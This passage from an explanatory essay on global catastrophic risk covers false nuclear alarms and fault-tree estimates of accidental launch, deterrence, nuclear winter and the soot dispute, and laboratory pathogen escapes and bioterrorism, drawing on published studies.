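Much of what happened in 1979 and 1980 fits high-reliability theory. Officers compared the computers' output with the sensors and believed the sensors. NORAD launched fighters in November but not in June. It also set up a separate test centre, which cost 16 million dollars according to GAO, to keep test data out of the live system. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war, saying that people had correctly judged the false information and prevented any irrevocable step.

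The details of June 1980 also fit Perrow's theory well. The message that caused the alarm was meant to make the communication lines more reliable. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the false warnings that were alarming everyone else. An officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as part of the normal response to such a conference, although NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was wrong. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while trying to find it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

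The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear forces. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the same alarms could have been far more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or serious tension. He also thought that officials had avoided the deeper problems in the command system by blaming a cheap chip or an operator with the wrong tape. GAO testimony from 1985 gives his view some support, since it found that false alarms had continued even though NORAD had addressed the problems behind the earlier ones.

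The absence of a nuclear war cannot settle the argument, because Perrow's theory allows accidents to be rare. A more useful question is whether the checks are independent. If satellites and radar each have a one in a thousand chance of giving a false warning at some moment, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both do so is one in a million. But in November 1979, the false data entered the system after the sensors, and the four command centres agreed because they had all received it. The raw sensor data provided a separate check, which revealed the mistake. Backups are therefore valuable, as high-reliability theory claims, but only if they do not share a source of error, which can be hard to know in advance.

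### Estimating the probability

Barrett and colleagues estimated the risk with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. If ordinary false alarms occur *x* times a year, each has a chance *p* of reaching the leaders, and the leaders then have a chance *q* of firing, the yearly rate of inadvertent launches from these alarms is *x* × *p* × *q*. The model adds the rates from three sources: serious false alarms, lesser alarms that nobody resolves in time during a crisis, and nuclear terrorism that looks like an enemy attack. If the total rate is λ, the probability of at least one inadvertent launch in a year is 1 − e^(−λ).

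The alarm figures come from American records for 1977 to 1983. Each year there were between 43 and 255 display conferences about possible threats, and either no threat assessment conferences or two. The most likely chance of a crisis is 2 per cent a year, or one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years, and the upper limit is 6 per cent. A crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.

In the model, shortening the time leaders have to decide leaves many more alarms unresolved. If resolving an alarm takes *y* minutes on average and leaders have *w* minutes, the chance that it remains unresolved is e^(−w/y). With an average of 2 minutes, less than 1 per cent of alarms would remain unresolved if leaders had 10 minutes, compared with about 14 per cent if they had 4.

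The chance that leaders would fire in response to a false alarm is the hardest input to estimate, because none has ever done so. The researchers use a standard statistical method that starts by treating every probability as equally likely, then adjusts for the known cases. Applied to the Norwegian rocket alone, a single case without a launch, the method gives an average estimate of one in three. That number reflects how little evidence there is and is not a finding about how leaders behave.

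The researchers ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. They did this under two assumptions, because nobody knows whether leaders would ever believe a false alarm in a calm period. Their preprint gives the following yearly probabilities that the United States or Russia would launch missiles by mistake.

| Assumption | Mean | Median | Range containing 90 per cent of results |
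|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe one only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The first range runs from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 14, so the average alone is a poor summary. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single value. They think their figures for crises and terrorism are probably too high, but they also left out many ways the system could fail. They assumed that Russian systems behave much like American ones, and that false alarms are as common now as around 1980. They could not check the second assumption because NORAD had released no new false-alarm figures since the mid-1980s.

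The results are more useful for showing what affects the risk. Ordinary false alarms contribute far more to it than terrorism. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could be sure the other was doing so, the median in the first row would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent because leaders would have more time.

A small yearly risk can become large over a century. Barrett and colleagues cite Martin Hellman's rough estimate that the yearly risk of nuclear war between the two countries, from all causes, is around 1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of getting through a hundred years without such a war would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, which leaves about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. By the same calculation, a yearly risk of 0.02 per cent gives about 2 per cent over a century, while 7 per cent makes war almost certain.

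This conversion assumes that the risk stays the same every year, and it can mislead when the yearly figure averages very different possibilities. Suppose the true yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent. The average is 1 per cent, but the probability of war within a century is about 43 per cent, half of the 87 per cent that a yearly risk of 2 per cent would give. All these figures are for the start of a war. Its effects on humanity would depend on how many weapons the two sides used and what they hit.

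### Safeguards or luck?

A near miss shows that a dangerous error can occur and that something stopped it from becoming a disaster. This is reassuring only if the same thing would be there next time. The separate sensors that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were part of the design, but the blocked stairway on B-59, if Ketov was right about it, was luck. Petrov's judgement falls somewhere in between, because the Soviet system had a person in that position for a reason, but another officer might have passed the warning on.

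Six escapes are too few to show that the safeguards are strong. If each of the incidents described above had an independent 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of escaping all six would be 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent, so the actual record would be unsurprising. Even with a 39 per cent chance of war each time, there would be about one chance in twenty of escaping every one. The equal probabilities are a simplification, since the incidents were probably not equally dangerous.

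The record since 1945 is also subject to survivorship bias, because a nuclear war would leave fewer people, or none, to observe it. The bias is weaker than in the record of human extinction, since many people would probably survive a nuclear war and know that the safeguards had failed. The absence of nuclear war is therefore still evidence against a very high yearly risk, though the bias weakens it.

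Secrecy distorts the record too. Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years, and the public did not learn of the false alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. Other incidents may still be undisclosed. In 2016, a follow-up by Barrett for RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

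Human judgement was important in most of these escapes, but some systems allow less of it. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating after an attack had killed or cut off its leaders. If contact with them had ceased and nuclear weapons had exploded, a few officers in a bunker could start the launch. National Security Archive researchers contrast this with the American emphasis on human safeguards. With Perimeter, fewer people could stop a mistake at the last step. But leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning.

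## What would a deliberate nuclear war do to humanity?

Leaders could also start a nuclear war knowing that no attack is on its way, because they expect to gain by it or to lose less than they would by waiting. Governments rely mainly on deterrence to prevent this. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review that the US Congress requested, reports that early in the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to build enough destructive power that fear of catastrophic retaliation would keep the other from ever striking first.

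### How deterrence can fail

Deterrence works only if leaders believe that enough of the enemy's weapons would survive a first strike and that the enemy would use them. Leaders must also prefer the present situation to a nuclear exchange, but a government about to lose a war, and perhaps its hold on power, has less to protect.

Nuclear weapons do not reliably stop their owners from fighting each other, as India and Pakistan did in 2025. IPS Noticias' *Potencias nucleares modernizan sus arsenales ante creciente tensión militar* (2026) reports that Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), named that conflict among the events that call the logic of deterrence into question. But neither country used a nuclear weapon, so the conflict is consistent with the weaker claim that deterrence limits wars between nuclear powers even when it fails to prevent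 them.

A conventional war could turn nuclear through limited first use. A state that is losing might explode one small nuclear weapon over a military target, hoping to frighten its enemy into stopping. Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 appears to have widened the circumstances in which it could use nuclear weapons, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, their yearly count for SIPRI. They suggest that the mixed performance of Russia's conventional weapons in Ukraine could make it rely more heavily on nuclear ones.

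The enemy might not realise that a nuclear attack is limited. The United States has about 25 warheads of 8 kilotons, each roughly half as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They fly on the same type of Trident missile as warheads of 90 and 455 kilotons, and radar cannot show which kind is on board. Most of Russia's shorter-range nuclear delivery systems can also carry conventional warheads, so an opponent could mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one. Nobody knows how often a small nuclear exchange would grow into a large one, because no two countries have ever fought a nuclear war.

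Fear of being struck first can also push both sides towards war. Suppose a leader expects losses of 100 units if the enemy strikes first, but only 60 if his own country does, because his missiles would destroy some of the enemy's. If *p* is the chance that the enemy will attack, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first looks better once *p* is above 0.6. The enemy can make the same calculation, and each side raises its estimate of *p* when it realises that the other is making it.

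Missile submarines can weaken this temptation because they are hard to find and destroy. If a first strike would still leave the attacker with losses of 95, *p* has to exceed 0.95 before striking makes sense. But Kristensen and Korda point out that submarines close to another country's coast can have the opposite effect, because their missiles arrive so quickly.

Both leaders in this example prefer peace to any exchange of strikes and would destroy cities only as a means to an end, so nuclear war is a conflict risk. Two hostile governments have something to bargain over, provided each can trust the other to keep the bargain. Offering a settlement to a terrorist who wants mass death is unlikely to help, because a successful attack gives him what he wants.

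### The weapons available

Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantling.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, including retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
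| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. Military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in a year, although much of that increase reflects a revised estimate for Russia. The figures are also becoming less certain because New START, the treaty under which the two countries declared their deployed long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

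### Blast, fire and fallout

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that burns people and ignites materials kilometres away, unless hills, walls or particles in the air block it. A shock wave then knocks down buildings. The National Academies describe the shock wave's effect on fires as poorly understood, because it can put out flames but also leave smouldering rubble that starts larger fires. If enough material burns in the right weather, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which drives a strong column of hot air upwards.

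A bomb that explodes at or near the ground also lifts pulverised debris into the mushroom cloud. Some of this debris falls nearby as highly radioactive fallout within 24 hours, while smaller particles travel around the world and last longer. The worst contamination would be close to the targets, but smoke from the fires could affect the whole planet. There could be many times more smoke than material in the mushroom cloud. The National Academies did not evaluate fallout, which was outside the scope Congress had set.

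### From soot to famine

Nuclear winter is global cooling caused by soot that burning cities send into the upper atmosphere. Its severity depends on a chain of quantities, beginning with how much soot gets into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather:

soot in the stratosphere = number of fires × fuel burned in each × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that rises high enough

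The effect of a nuclear war on the climate depends heavily on how high the smoke rises. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 fires burn 3 million tonnes of material each and 2 per cent of it becomes soot, producing 6 million tonnes. If 80 per cent of that soot reaches the stratosphere, the total there is 4.8 million tonnes. If only 5 per cent does, the total is 0.3 million tonnes, and the effect on the climate is far smaller.

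How long soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and contact with the ground remove it within days or weeks. The stratosphere has almost no rain and little vertical mixing, so soot can remain there for years. Sunlight also warms the dark particles, which heat the air around them and make it rise further. Scientists observed this after forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020. The smoke rose high into the stratosphere and lasted for many months, but it contained at most 20,000 tonnes of soot. A war that lofts 5 million tonnes would put up at least 250 times as much, so the fires support the mechanism only on a much smaller scale.

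The estimate of more than 5 billion deaths that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites comes from a 2022 study that used climate, crop and fishery models to calculate the food supply after six possible wars. Five are between India and Pakistan. The sixth is between Russia and the United States with its allies, and includes attacks on China.

| Weapons exploded over cities | Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
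|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Five million tonnes of soot would reduce sunlight over the world's farmland by 10 watts per square metre and lower the temperature by up to 1.5°C. With 150 million tonnes, sunlight would fall by 130 watts per square metre and the temperature by up to 14.8°C. The cooling would peak within two years, last for more than ten, and weaken the summer monsoon rains.

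Crops then fail because the growing season becomes too cold and dark for them to ripen. In the smallest war, calories from the main crops fall by an average of 7 per cent over the first five years, more than any drop since world records began in 1961. They fall by up to half with 47 million tonnes of soot, and by about 90 per cent with 150 million. Fish could not fill the gap, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5 per cent of the world's calories.

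Countries that took no part in the war could lose more food to the cooling than those that fought it. In the largest modelled war between India and Pakistan, if trade stops and farmers go on feeding animals as before, the food supply falls by 91 per cent in Russia and 86 per cent in the United States, but by 22 per cent in India and 20 per cent in Pakistan. The difference arises because the cold does most harm to farming further north. The warring countries would also face ruined cities and contaminated land, which the food model does not include.

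The war would also damage the ozone layer. Smoke in the stratosphere and nitrogen oxides from the explosions would destroy ozone, letting through more ultraviolet light. Thick smoke absorbs ultraviolet light, so exposure might be greatest when the sky had begun to clear but the ozone had not yet recovered. The crop model does not include ozone loss, and the National Academies found that earlier studies of it had not properly represented the organic particles in smoke.

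### The assumptions behind the death tolls

The famine figures depend on what people do as well as on the weather. The team assumed that countries would use up their stored food in the first year, that all international food trade would then stop, and that half the grain now fed to livestock would go to people instead. It also assumed that within each country, some people would receive 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to survive on, and everyone else would receive nothing. The last column of the table shows how many people would receive nothing.

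The end of trade accounts for a large part of the toll in the smaller wars. The team calculated that if trade had stopped in a normal year, domestic harvests in 2010 could have fed only 94.8 per cent of the population, leaving about 350 million people without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, because the war figure assumes that people eat some of the animals' grain. With no waste, all feed grain going to people and perfectly fair global distribution, there would be enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. No plausible response to a war would achieve this, but it shows that famine deaths in a war between India and Pakistan would depend on how food is used and shared as well as on cold weather.

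Trade could also fail even if the war did not cool the climate much. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a "limited" exchange could raise food prices sharply, knock out water and power systems, and overwhelm governments when people most needed them.

The estimates would have been lower if the team had included hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little light, such as mushrooms. They would have been higher if it had included shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts and the extra ultraviolet light.

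The assumed wars are very large for today's arsenals. In the largest, 4,400 weapons fall on cities, more than the 4,012 warheads that Kristensen and Korda count as deployed worldwide. The largest war between India and Pakistan uses 500 weapons, but the two countries together have only about 360. Stored warheads could supply the rest of the 4,400, and many American and Russian weapons are more powerful than 100 kilotons. But the National Academies think a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and they recommend scenarios that include targets outside cities, where there is less to burn. Their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads.

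### A danger discovered after the weapons

Governments built these arsenals before anyone had worked out how using them would affect the climate. In 1982, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from a nuclear war would darken the sky. At the end of 1983, American scientists published the first detailed estimates of the cooling in *Science* and popularized the term "nuclear winter". By then, 38 years after the first nuclear explosion, the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads.

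A deliberate nuclear war was always a conflict risk, since everybody knew what the bombs would do to cities. For almost four decades, planners did not foresee that it could also cause a famine among people who had no part in the fighting. The discovery also affects deterrence, because if a large attack could starve the country that launched it, a first strike would be self-destructive even if it destroyed every enemy missile. That gives leaders another reason for restraint, but only if they believe the science.

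### The dispute over soot

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, challenged the estimates in 2018. Earlier studies had assumed how high the soot would go. Reisner's team simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke for the war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the great majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather would soon remove it. The cooling was much weaker than in earlier studies, and no run produced a nuclear winter.

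They also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed high in the atmosphere from the start, and found cooling similar to that in earlier studies. For a war of this size, the two sides therefore largely agree about what soot would do once it was high enough, but disagree about how much would get there.

Alan Robock of Rutgers University and his colleagues, who had modelled the same war in 2007, replied that the Los Alamos fire was unrepresentative. The simulated district resembled a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn per square metre than a crowded city in India or Pakistan. They also objected that the simulation had stopped before all the fuel had burned. The Los Alamos team ran further simulations and stood by its conclusion.

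Robock's objection about fuel is strong because a fire with more fuel can release more heat and carry its smoke higher. However, it does not show that fires in real cities would lift as much soot as his group assumed. Collapsed buildings may burn slowly for lack of oxygen, and rain forming inside the smoke column could wash soot out before it reached the stratosphere. But moisture can also help smoke rise, because water vapour gives off heat as it condenses.

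The National Academies did not settle the dispute. Their committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect any of its war scenarios to a particular amount of cooling. It identified the fires and their smoke, along with human behaviour, as among the most uncertain parts of the chain. Researchers have poor data on how much burnable material cities contain, and the great urban fires of the past may be a poor guide to how modern buildings would burn. The committee recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs, so that they could trace any differences in the results to their source. At the study's launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, it urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases.

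Scientists were still divided a few months later, Ross (2025) reported in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. The next major assessment will come from a panel of 21 experts that the United Nations set up to study the effects of nuclear war, including fallout. The panel will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The UN's last study of this kind dates from 1988. In the first vote on the new panel, 144 states voted in favour and only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024). China voted for the panel and the United States abstained.

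The possible death toll of a very large war spans a very wide range because the question of the fires is unresolved. In the biggest scenario, explosions kill 360 million people, about 5 per cent of the 6.7 billion in the model and below the threshold of a tenth of humanity. The 5.3 billion people left without food are about 80 per cent.

### Could a nuclear war end the species?

Even in the worst of these scenarios, about 1.4 billion people could survive on the remaining harvest, given the team's assumptions about who would eat. This is far fewer than the 3 billion left after subtracting 5 billion deaths from today's population, because the model uses the smaller population of 2010. The estimate also depends on food being shared unequally. In most countries, equal rations would provide less than a resting body needs, and everyone would soon starve.

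Australia could still feed itself in the model because its wheat harvest holds up, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. Both would probably receive many refugees. The sea would remain partly productive, with plankton growth falling by at most 37 per cent. The cold would kill everyone only if food production failed even in the most favourable places, and for longer than small groups could live on stored food and fishing. The National Academies say that spreading snow and ice might reflect enough sunlight to prolong the cold greatly, but they do not estimate how likely this is.

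Like ÓhÉigeartaigh, most researchers who have reviewed the evidence think that nuclear war alone would be unlikely to cause extinction. But Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki and is a deputy chair of the UN panel, told reporters at the panel's first meeting that he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. The panel had not yet assessed the evidence. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of health researchers, concluded that nuclear war could threaten humanity's survival by 2100 but was unlikely to, according to *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026), a news report.

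Extinction is more plausible if something else strikes the survivors. A population that had lost its hospitals, transport and food reserves would be less able to withstand a new disease or another war. These combined disasters are much harder to model than the cooling. Even if a billion people survived the first few years, their descendants might not be able to rebuild.

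## Could an engineered disease destroy humanity, by escape or by attack?

A contagious disease copies itself, so one infected laboratory worker or a small group of attackers could start a pandemic, whereas devastating several continents with nuclear weapons would take thousands of warheads. Disease has also passed the stricter threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, put the toll of the sixth-century plague of Justinian at about 25 million people, more than 10 per cent of everyone alive.

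That plague was natural. Biologists can now alter viruses and bacteria, and some have made influenza viruses that pass more easily between mammals. Such a virus could get out by accident, or somebody could release it on purpose.

### Escapes from laboratories

In 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus spread around the world, twenty years after H1N1 had disappeared from humans. The illness was mostly mild and mainly affected people in their early twenties or younger, who had never been exposed to H1N1. The virus's genes were almost identical to those of samples from about 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they pass from person to person, so this one had probably been in a freezer for most of the time since.

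How the virus got out is still disputed. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) treats an accidental release during laboratory work as established, and notes that many samples of the virus were sensitive to temperature, a typical feature of the weakened strains in live vaccines. *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* (2024) leaves open whether the cause was a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial. According to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* (2024), nobody has confirmed any of these theories.

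The danger was foreseeable. In April 1976, experts at a World Health Organization meeting urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain because the virus might spread, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006). The 1977 pandemic, which a laboratory or vaccine trial may have started by accident, is the best evidence that an escaped virus can spread worldwide, although nobody had engineered this one to be more dangerous.

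A similar accident could have happened in 2005, when laboratories in 18 countries received test kits containing a type of influenza that had not circulated since 1968. People born after that year had no immunity to it. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples.

In 1979, a Soviet plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released a plume of anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) describes the outbreak as one of the largest known outbreaks of anthrax in humans. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak stayed local. The plant was part of a weapons programme, so preparing for a deliberate attack had put people who lived nearby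 at risk of an accident.

The virus that causes SARS, a lung disease that passes between people, escaped from three laboratories after the natural epidemic ended in July 2003. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) attribute all three escapes to errors in procedure.

| Date | Place | People exposed | Cases |
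|---|---|---|---|
| August 2003 | Singapore | 84 | 1 |
| December 2003 | Taiwan | 74 | 1 |
| April 2004 | Beijing | 747 | 11 |

Health workers stopped the Beijing outbreak by finding and isolating people who might have caught the virus. This works well against SARS because patients mostly infect others after they become ill. It would work less well against influenza, which people can pass on before they notice symptoms.

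The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. In January 2025, the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. In June 2025, a World Health Organization expert group reported that the weight of the available evidence suggested that the virus had spread from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not supplied all the information the group had requested.

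### Counting the accidents

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, databases and news reports for the years 2000 to 2021. They found 309 laboratory-acquired infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of pathogens. Errors in procedure caused 69 per cent of the infections. Most of the infections did not involve pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Half came from one type of salmonella, including 109 in an American outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories.

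The largest escape came from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. The factory had used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, even though humans usually get the disease from animals and rarely from each other.

These totals depend heavily on who reports accidents. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, which probably reflects its reporting habits more than the quality of its laboratories. Blacksell and colleagues found three infections in Canada in almost 22 years, while *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine in six years. A later search by several members of Blacksell's team, published as *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 cases between 2000 and 2024. Three more years of accidents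 are unlikely to explain the whole increase from 309.

Even the SARS escapes are hard to count. For one Chinese laboratory, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) lists four separate cases, while Blacksell and colleagues list a single escape with 11 cases. When a disease is already common, a laboratory worker who falls ill may have caught it outside the laboratory. Blacksell and colleagues warn that the known cases may be only "the tip of the iceberg", although more serious accidents may also be more likely to be reported.

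### From an infection to a pandemic

Calculating an accident rate requires a record of how much work laboratories did as well as a count of accidents. The United States has such records for work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories submitted 639 reports of possible releases, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013). Eleven involved infections, and none of the infected people died or passed the disease on.

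Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used these records to estimate the risk of making influenza viruses more transmissible. They multiplied three quantities:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of an infection × chance that it causes a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

Four of the infections happened during 2,044 laboratory-years of work at the second-highest safety level, a rate of about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. Simulations and simple models put the chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at 5 to 60 per cent. Together, these figures give each laboratory a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent risk of causing a pandemic in a given year.

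To estimate the death toll, they assumed that the virus would infect between 24 and 38 per cent of 7 billion people, the same range as in past influenza pandemics, and kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected. The highest fatality rate comes from known human cases of H5N1 bird flu. They calculated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each laboratory-year.

Their paper gives the range of deaths in a pandemic as 2 million to 1.4 billion. This appears to be a slip, because their inputs yield about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The expected toll of 2,000 also fits a minimum of about 17 million, not 2 million.

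Lipsitch and Inglesby present the calculation as an illustration and list reasons why its result could be too high or too low. The risk could be lower because most of this research takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and because a virus that spreads between animals might not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include work at other safety levels, so the true accident rate at the second-highest level must be above 0.2 per cent. Laboratories in some other countries may also be less careful.

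Even if the risk at each laboratory is small, the total risk grows with the number of laboratories. By 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026). If Lipsitch and Inglesby's range applied to each of them, the chance of at least one pandemic in ten years would be about 1.4 to 13 per cent.

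### Why one estimate is millions of times lower

Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam who does this kind of research, started from the same American records but reached a very different result. He calculated in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people less than once every 33 billion years.

| Quantity | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier, for his own laboratory |
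|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection, per year | 0.2% | Below 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |

The figures in the first row differ by a factor of about 2,000. None of the 11 American infections involved a virus, so Fouchier assumed a lower starting rate. He then reduced it to allow for sealed cabinets, experienced staff who work in pairs, vaccination and antiviral drugs.

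The second row makes the larger difference, a factor of 20,000. Fouchier divided the chance of spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, and by another 100 because quarantine would prevent nearly all contact with other people. He then halved it because a virus adapted to ferrets should spread less well between humans.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected that several of these factors were not supported by data. They argued that vaccines and drugs would probably cut infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8, and then only if the treatments worked against the altered virus. Many workers in the American records already had such protection, so Fouchier had counted part of its benefit twice. The records showed no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, but by a standard statistical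 rule the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent a year.

Their most important objection is that quarantine and drugs help only if somebody notices the infection. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed and then has a 60 per cent chance of spreading, the overall chance of spread cannot fall below 6 per cent, however good the quarantine is. Even with Fouchier's own figure for infections, his laboratory would then cause an outbreak about once every 17 million years instead of once every 33 billion. Accidents can also happen outside secure laboratories. In three American incidents in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of them because they wrongly believed it was safe.

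Fouchier also thinks the assumed death toll is unrealistic. Doctors may miss mild cases of bird flu, which would make the virus look deadlier than it is, and results in ferrets may not carry over to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby answer that scientists justified the experiments by saying ferrets help predict which viruses threaten humans. If ferrets are a poor guide, the research is less useful as well as less dangerous.

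Fouchier's estimate is hard to believe because it depends on every safeguard working as planned. The higher estimate may still be too high for his laboratory, because its precautions probably reduce the risk by some unknown amount. He is more convincing when he points out that natural influenza pandemics have come about once every 30 years, which makes nature the more likely source of the next one.

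### States and terrorists

Eleven states ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, according to the histories that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use. They count 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one led to an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted until 1992, although the Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning such weapons, which had been in force since 1975. Its scientists altered diseases to make them more harmful and harder to treat. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of no evidence that any state has directly tried to build a biological weapon that could end humanity.

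States have good reason not to use a contagious weapon, since the disease could spread back to the country that released it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think this restraint could weaken if the treaty banning biological weapons broke down. A government might then want a disease that threatened everyone, as a deterrent.

Terrorists have done far less harm with disease than states have. A review of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 found that only one was deadly, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people.

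Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult with plenty of money and scientifically trained members, tried to make a weapon out of anthrax. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a vaccine strain that does not make people ill, and none of its biological attacks is known to have killed anyone. It then turned to a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The cult's failure with anthrax shows that money and university degrees are not enough to make a working biological weapon. A group that works in secret also has trouble consulting specialists or getting outsiders to check its results.

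### Who would want to kill everyone?

In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Phil Torres (2016) asks who would press a button that would destroy humanity if every citizen had one. Someone who meant to cause extinction would have to want everyone else dead and not care about surviving. This excludes nearly all states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and expect their own side to live in it. Suicide bombers usually die for a group they hope will survive.

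*Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (Torres, 2016) lists the kinds of people who might destroy humanity if they could. They include individuals who want to kill as many people as possible and then die, extreme environmentalists who think the Earth would be better off without humans, and religious groups who believe the world must end before a better one can begin. The paper also lists artificial intelligence as a possible threat. There are a few real examples of such people, including the Gaia Liberation Front, which openly argued for human extinction and suggested engineered viruses as the means.

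Aum's aim is less clear. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that it sought biological weapons in order to cause extinction, but according to ÓhÉigeartaigh it planned to spare its own few thousand members. By Torres's test, the cult was not suicidal. But it could still have caused extinction if it had released a contagious disease in the mistaken belief that it could protect its members. Torres's argument shows that few people would aim at extinction, but it is less reassuring about attackers who want a smaller disaster and lose control of it.

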